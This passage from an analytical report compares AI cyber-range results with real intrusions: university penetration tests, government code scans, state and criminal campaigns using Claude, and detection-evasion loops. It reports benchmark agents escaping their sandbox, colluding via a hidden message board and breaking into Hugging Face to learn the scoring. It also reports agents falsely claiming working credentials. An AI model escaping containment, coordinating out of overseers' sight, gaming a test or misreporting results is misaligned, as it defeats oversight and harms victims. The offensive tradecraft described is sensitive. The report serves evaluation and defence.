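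Running a weaker model on the same range is a useful control, because if a model without the intended skill reaches the goal, the range probably has a shortcut. GPT-4o, already an old model, was one of those that beat CVE-Bench by overwhelming a server, and more than one model found loopholes in several tasks. ddkang's *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents' success rates fell when the benchmark's makers closed such loopholes.

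A weak control model's failure does not rule out a shortcut, since some shortcuts take skill to find. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures did not reveal the router fault in Zero Energy. A stricter control is to give the strong model a copy of the range with one necessary link removed. In the five-machine network, the evaluator could delete the backup server's password from the reception computer. If the agent still captured the database, the evaluator would know it had found another way in.

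## Whether range results match intrusions on live networks

The most direct way to check a range's results would be to run the same agents on the range and on a live network. A few organisations have come close by letting AI agents attack their real systems under supervision. Records of criminal and state intrusions show what attackers do with AI outside supervised tests, but they come from companies and governments that choose what to publish.

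### ARTEMIS on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, a Stanford-led team (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents against ten penetration testers, professionals who break into systems with the owner's permission. The tests took place on the computer science networks of a large research university, which had 12 subnets and about 8,000 hosts, some 400 times as many as The Last Ones. The agents and the human testers all worked from a Kali Linux machine, and the human testers also had a student's account.

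The testers received $2,000 each and had up to ten hours. Each valid vulnerability they reported earned points for its technical difficulty and seriousness. The test had no target deep inside the network, such as a database or password hash, so a tester could score well without pivoting.

ARTEMIS is the team's own scaffold. A supervising model divides the work among sub-agents, up to eight at once in this test, and another component checks their findings before submitting them. A version that mixed models from several companies came second and beat nine of the ten people. A version that used only OpenAI's GPT-5 came seventh and beat five of them. The researchers devised the scoring formula themselves, but it hardly affects the main result, since the mixed-model version would still have come second if scored only on seriousness and third if scored only on difficulty.

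The agents' findings were wrong far more often than the people's. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22 findings, seven of them wrong, while the ten people submitted 71, two of them wrong. ARTEMIS once reported that default passwords had worked when the server had sent it back to the login page. On a range, an agent can usually tell whether an attack worked, because it either has the flag or doesn't. On a live network it has to judge for itself, and acting on a password that doesn't work wastes time and may set off an alert.

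Lin and colleagues also noticed that the best human testers were more likely to use a vulnerability to get further in, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. ARTEMIS reported minor flaws in a remote-control tool but missed a much more serious one that eight of the ten people found, partly because it couldn't operate the tool's graphical interface. Agents made a similar mistake with the company wiki in AgentCyberRange. However, the test rewarded reports, so moving on quickly was not unreasonable.

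The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four vulnerabilities that ARTEMIS had missed. It found each of them with at least one level of hint, so its main difficulty was spotting weaknesses rather than exploiting them. Hints about weaknesses also helped GPT-5.5 in AgentCyberRange, so the live network and range results match on this point.

Range and live-network results differ sharply for Incalmo, the software layer that helped Sonnet 4 capture at least one target in 37 of 40 simulated networks. When Lin and colleagues ran it with GPT-5 on the university network, it stalled early in reconnaissance and found nothing. They attribute the failure to its rigid task plan. Incalmo's developers had tested it on networks of at most 50 hosts. This was only one run, with a different model, but critics of small, tidy ranges would have predicted the failure.

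Scores on capture-the-flag puzzles were an even worse guide. Three of the agents also have scores on Cybench.

| Scaffold and model | Cybench challenges solved | Score on the live network | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 | 4 of 7 |

GPT-5 did about equally well on the puzzles with ARTEMIS and with CyAgent, a simpler scaffold, but on the live network its score was nearly three times as high with ARTEMIS. CyAgent stopped after less than two hours, while ARTEMIS ran for the full ten. With CyAgent, the model that was better at puzzles did slightly worse on the network. Each combination of model and scaffold ran only once on the live network, so small differences in score mean little. The large gap between GPT-5's two live-network scores supports AISI's decision to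 measure long attacks separately from single skills.

The university's IT staff knew about the exercise and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. So although the machines were real, the study, like most ranges, did not test the agents against a defence.

### Tests on government systems

AISI's July 2026 search of its own cloud platform is better evidence about chained attacks. A model found a five-step route to other users' data that nobody had planted. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

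AISI tried three methods. In one, a model worked as an autonomous agent, and in another, a security researcher approved each of the model's actions. Both methods found the route, so the agent did not need the researcher's help. AISI says the skills involved are similar to those its ranges test. The result supports the finding from Zero Energy that models can discover routes nobody designed, and extends it to a cloud platform, a type of environment that AISI's published ranges don't include.

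But the chain had only five steps, and the agent began with a legitimate account. AISI also doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the agent's success rate can't be compared with those from AISI's ranges. AISI could publish the case because it had fixed the flaws, and an organisation that hadn't fixed them would have good reason not to publish.

The remaining method was to have a model read the platform's source code. This produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical", but many described flaws that were less serious than the model rated them or that nobody could exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so this method took the most human time even though it was the easiest to start. ARTEMIS had a similar problem with false alarms on the university network.

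*When AI Leaves the Lab* (Government Cyber Coordination Centre, 2026) describes a larger exercise, in which teams from nine UK government organisations spent a month using AI models to scan code that the government had already published. The exercise did not test intrusions. The teams made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some were critical, including flaws that could have let an outsider run commands on government systems. The teams fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

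No agent had to enter a network or move through one, so the exercise is not evidence for or against the range results on lateral movement. It is relevant to initial access, because an attacker can read the same public code. The centre reports that, with a well-designed process, many models at or near the frontier scanned code about equally well. On The Last Ones, however, the best models were far ahead of the next best. Weaker models may therefore learn to find a way into a network some time before they can carry an attack through it.

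### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The hackers got the model to take part by pretending to work for security companies running defensive tests (Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025)).

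People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and the final choice of data to take. Between these decisions, Claude worked mostly alone. It collected credentials, tested which systems each one opened, mapped the internal network and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

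Anthropic estimated from the volume and pattern of requests that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical work". This share is hard to interpret because a model that makes thousands of requests will account for most of the activity, however important the human decisions are. A person who spends two minutes rejecting a bad plan may save the attack. Outside researchers were much more measured about the campaign's significance, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

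The campaign took place about seven months before any model completed The Last Ones. Models that could not yet finish a simulated attack on their own were already helping people break into real companies and government agencies, so failing a range is not a sign that a model is safe. This fits Rodriguez and colleagues' argument that a model can be dangerous by reducing the resources that parts of an attack require.

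Claude's mistakes in the campaign resembled ARTEMIS's. It said it had obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, since the hackers had to check everything it reported. No human checks an agent's claims in a range, so a range may have been the harder setting for these models.

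The comparison can't go much further because Anthropic did not name the victims or publish a full record of any intrusion. Outsiders can't count how many machines the hackers took over or how many of their attempts failed. The Record noted that Anthropic also did not explain why it linked the group to Beijing. Anthropic sees only how people use its own models, and it benefits from showing that it catches those who misuse them. Its account may still be accurate, but a "handful" of successes among 30 targets is too vague to compare with a range score.

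### Intrusions in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes many more cases, from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the hacking operations now used AI to carry out or coordinate attacks, but people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

In one intrusion, criminals started with a single stolen developer's token (a digital key that works like a password) and gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, they broke into a software provider and used its connections to steal data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work in a related theft of login tokens for more than 40 organisations, which took about 34 hours.

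These attackers moved quickly between systems by reusing credentials, as agents do in ranges. But they also crossed between a supplier's systems and its customers' systems, which ranges that simulate a single company leave out. This kind of movement can let an intruder reach hundreds of victims with the effort of attacking one.

None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, so attackers took control of some real networks without the kind of model that completed The Last Ones. This supports Peter Haigh's view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, at least those that criminals entered.

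One of the cases also involves evasion, GPT-6 Astra's weakest area in Irregular's tests. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malicious software. When the products detected it, the agents rewrote the software until they no longer did, and the group then used the new version in its attacks. The agents also did this for software that security products had flagged after the group deployed it. A model that usually fails to avoid detection on its first try could still be useful to an attacker who can keep revising their tools, although each detection on a victim's network might alert the staff there.

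Anthropic stresses that it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. These cases can show that attackers have done something, but not how often they succeed. The collection also omits attackers who used other companies' models and those Anthropic never noticed, who were presumably stealthier on average.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented intrusion by AI agents was accidental. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of their ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. Some of the agents escaped from the test environment to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published accounts of the intrusion, and outside researchers have examined the agents' own records.

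OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Greenblatt, who investigated with two METR staff members, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

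The agents got in through the system that processes users' datasets. They then gained greater privileges, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of connected servers) over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI later reported that the agents had gained administrator-level control of one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

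This was a complete chain on a live network, from initial access to theft, with no planted path. It supports what AISI found five months later on Zero Energy, and goes further because the agents also had to gain initial access. Credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed on the internet made this somewhat easier, but real attackers look for exposed credentials too.

The attack involved many agents working together, though, while AISI's range scores describe agents working separately. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking in, there would be a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. These agents also had an advantage over independent ones because they shared passwords and discoveries. A model that nearly always fails a range alone might be much more dangerous in such numbers, and the usual completion rate would not show this.

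OpenAI says an unreleased research model drove most of the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every run on Zero Energy. Those failures fairly measured what it could do by itself on a hardened network, but they would have been a poor guide to whether it could contribute to a real intrusion.

### How long the agents went unstopped

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most of these actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). The campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's systems (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

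Hugging Face took days to remove some very noisy intruders. If 1,000 of the failed actions touched its systems before it cut off access, the risk of expulsion would be roughly 0.1 per cent per failure, well below the 1 to 20 per cent in the earlier detection examples. At 0.1 per cent, an agent whose tries work half the time would finish a 32-step chain about 97 per cent of the time. The 1,000 is a guess and this is a single incident, but it suggests that noise may be less of a handicap on some live networks than tests with an alert defender imply.

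Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring system uncovered the attack. The company later changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its response had been slower over the weekend of the break-in. The AI defenders in the range experiments had a warning and a head start, which a company attacked on a weekend would not have.

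OpenAI was even slower, detecting the suspicious activity connected with the break-in on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Its monitoring had flagged unusual activity by agents in late June, but the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test.

The published accounts have gaps. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack by AI agents on 16 July, it could not identify the model behind them. OpenAI identified it five days later. Greenblatt's investigation covered only part of the events, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Even so, the public has learned far more than it usually does about an intrusion. If a criminal group had run the agents, there would be no account from the attackers' side.

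### Attacks that officials called AI-enabled

The attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, is a more typical case. On 27 November 2026, the department announced disruption to some online services, and it later confirmed that a cyber attack was the cause. Three days after the announcement, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attack was AI-enabled. He cited "the speed and nature of the activity" as evidence, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*.

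IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the government has not named the attackers, their tools or their methods. The department said it had no evidence that customers' data had been lost, but it was still investigating. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, since ordinary automated tools are fast too. Investigators may know much more than they have published, but there is no public information yet on whether the intruders moved between machines, so the attack is not evidence for or against the range results.

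The department took its services offline as a precaution, and some were still unavailable a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Real organisations evidently accept outages to contain an attack, as the AI defenders did in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. A range that counted only stolen data would score this response as a complete success, even if people could not reach their pension accounts for a week.

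The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, many of them using ready-made agentic offensive frameworks. These tools mostly exploit leaked or default passwords and careless configuration rather than new or even known vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some incidents brought services down or compromised systems, which could give an attacker a foothold.

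Attackers with cheap agents can try easy weaknesses on many organisations and skip those where the attempts fail, which is very different from the original research that the Astra models carried out in Zero Energy. ITPro cites the security company CrowdStrike's estimate that a China-linked group, Vapor Panda, used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The figure counts targets, whether or not the attacks succeeded. Richard Horne of the NCSC expects an unprecedented rise in incidents, which he attributes to AI letting attackers find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a huge scale, rather than to new kinds of attack (ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*).

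A range with one hardened network measures the most an agent can achieve against a difficult target. The attacks the NCSC describes depend more on how many easy targets an agent can find. Measuring that would require a test with hundreds of ordinary networks.

### How incidents begin

According to the NCSC's annual figures, reported by ITPro, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began with attackers exploiting internet-facing applications or remote-access services, sending phishing messages, or misusing valid accounts.

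All four are ways of getting into a network, and AISI's ranges mostly begin after that point. Phishing is furthest from what the ranges measure, because they have no users to deceive. Misusing valid accounts is closest, since agents in the ranges spend much of their time finding passwords and logging in with them. ITPro doesn't say how the 88 per cent divides among the four, so we can't tell from the figures which missing skill matters most.

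Getting into a network does not always lead to serious harm. Of the 1,831 attacks reported to the NCSC, 80 (about 4 per cent) were nationally significant, its most serious group. How serious an attack becomes presumably depends partly on how far the intruders get, which would make lateral movement one of the stages that decide the harm.

There could be other explanations for the figures, however. Some of the reported attackers may never have got in, and a minor intrusion at a hospital may matter more than a complete takeover of a small shop. Victims also have to notice an attack and decide to report it. To test range scores against real incidents, evaluators would need to know how many intruders with a foothold went on to control the network, and how many of those relied on an AI agent to do it.
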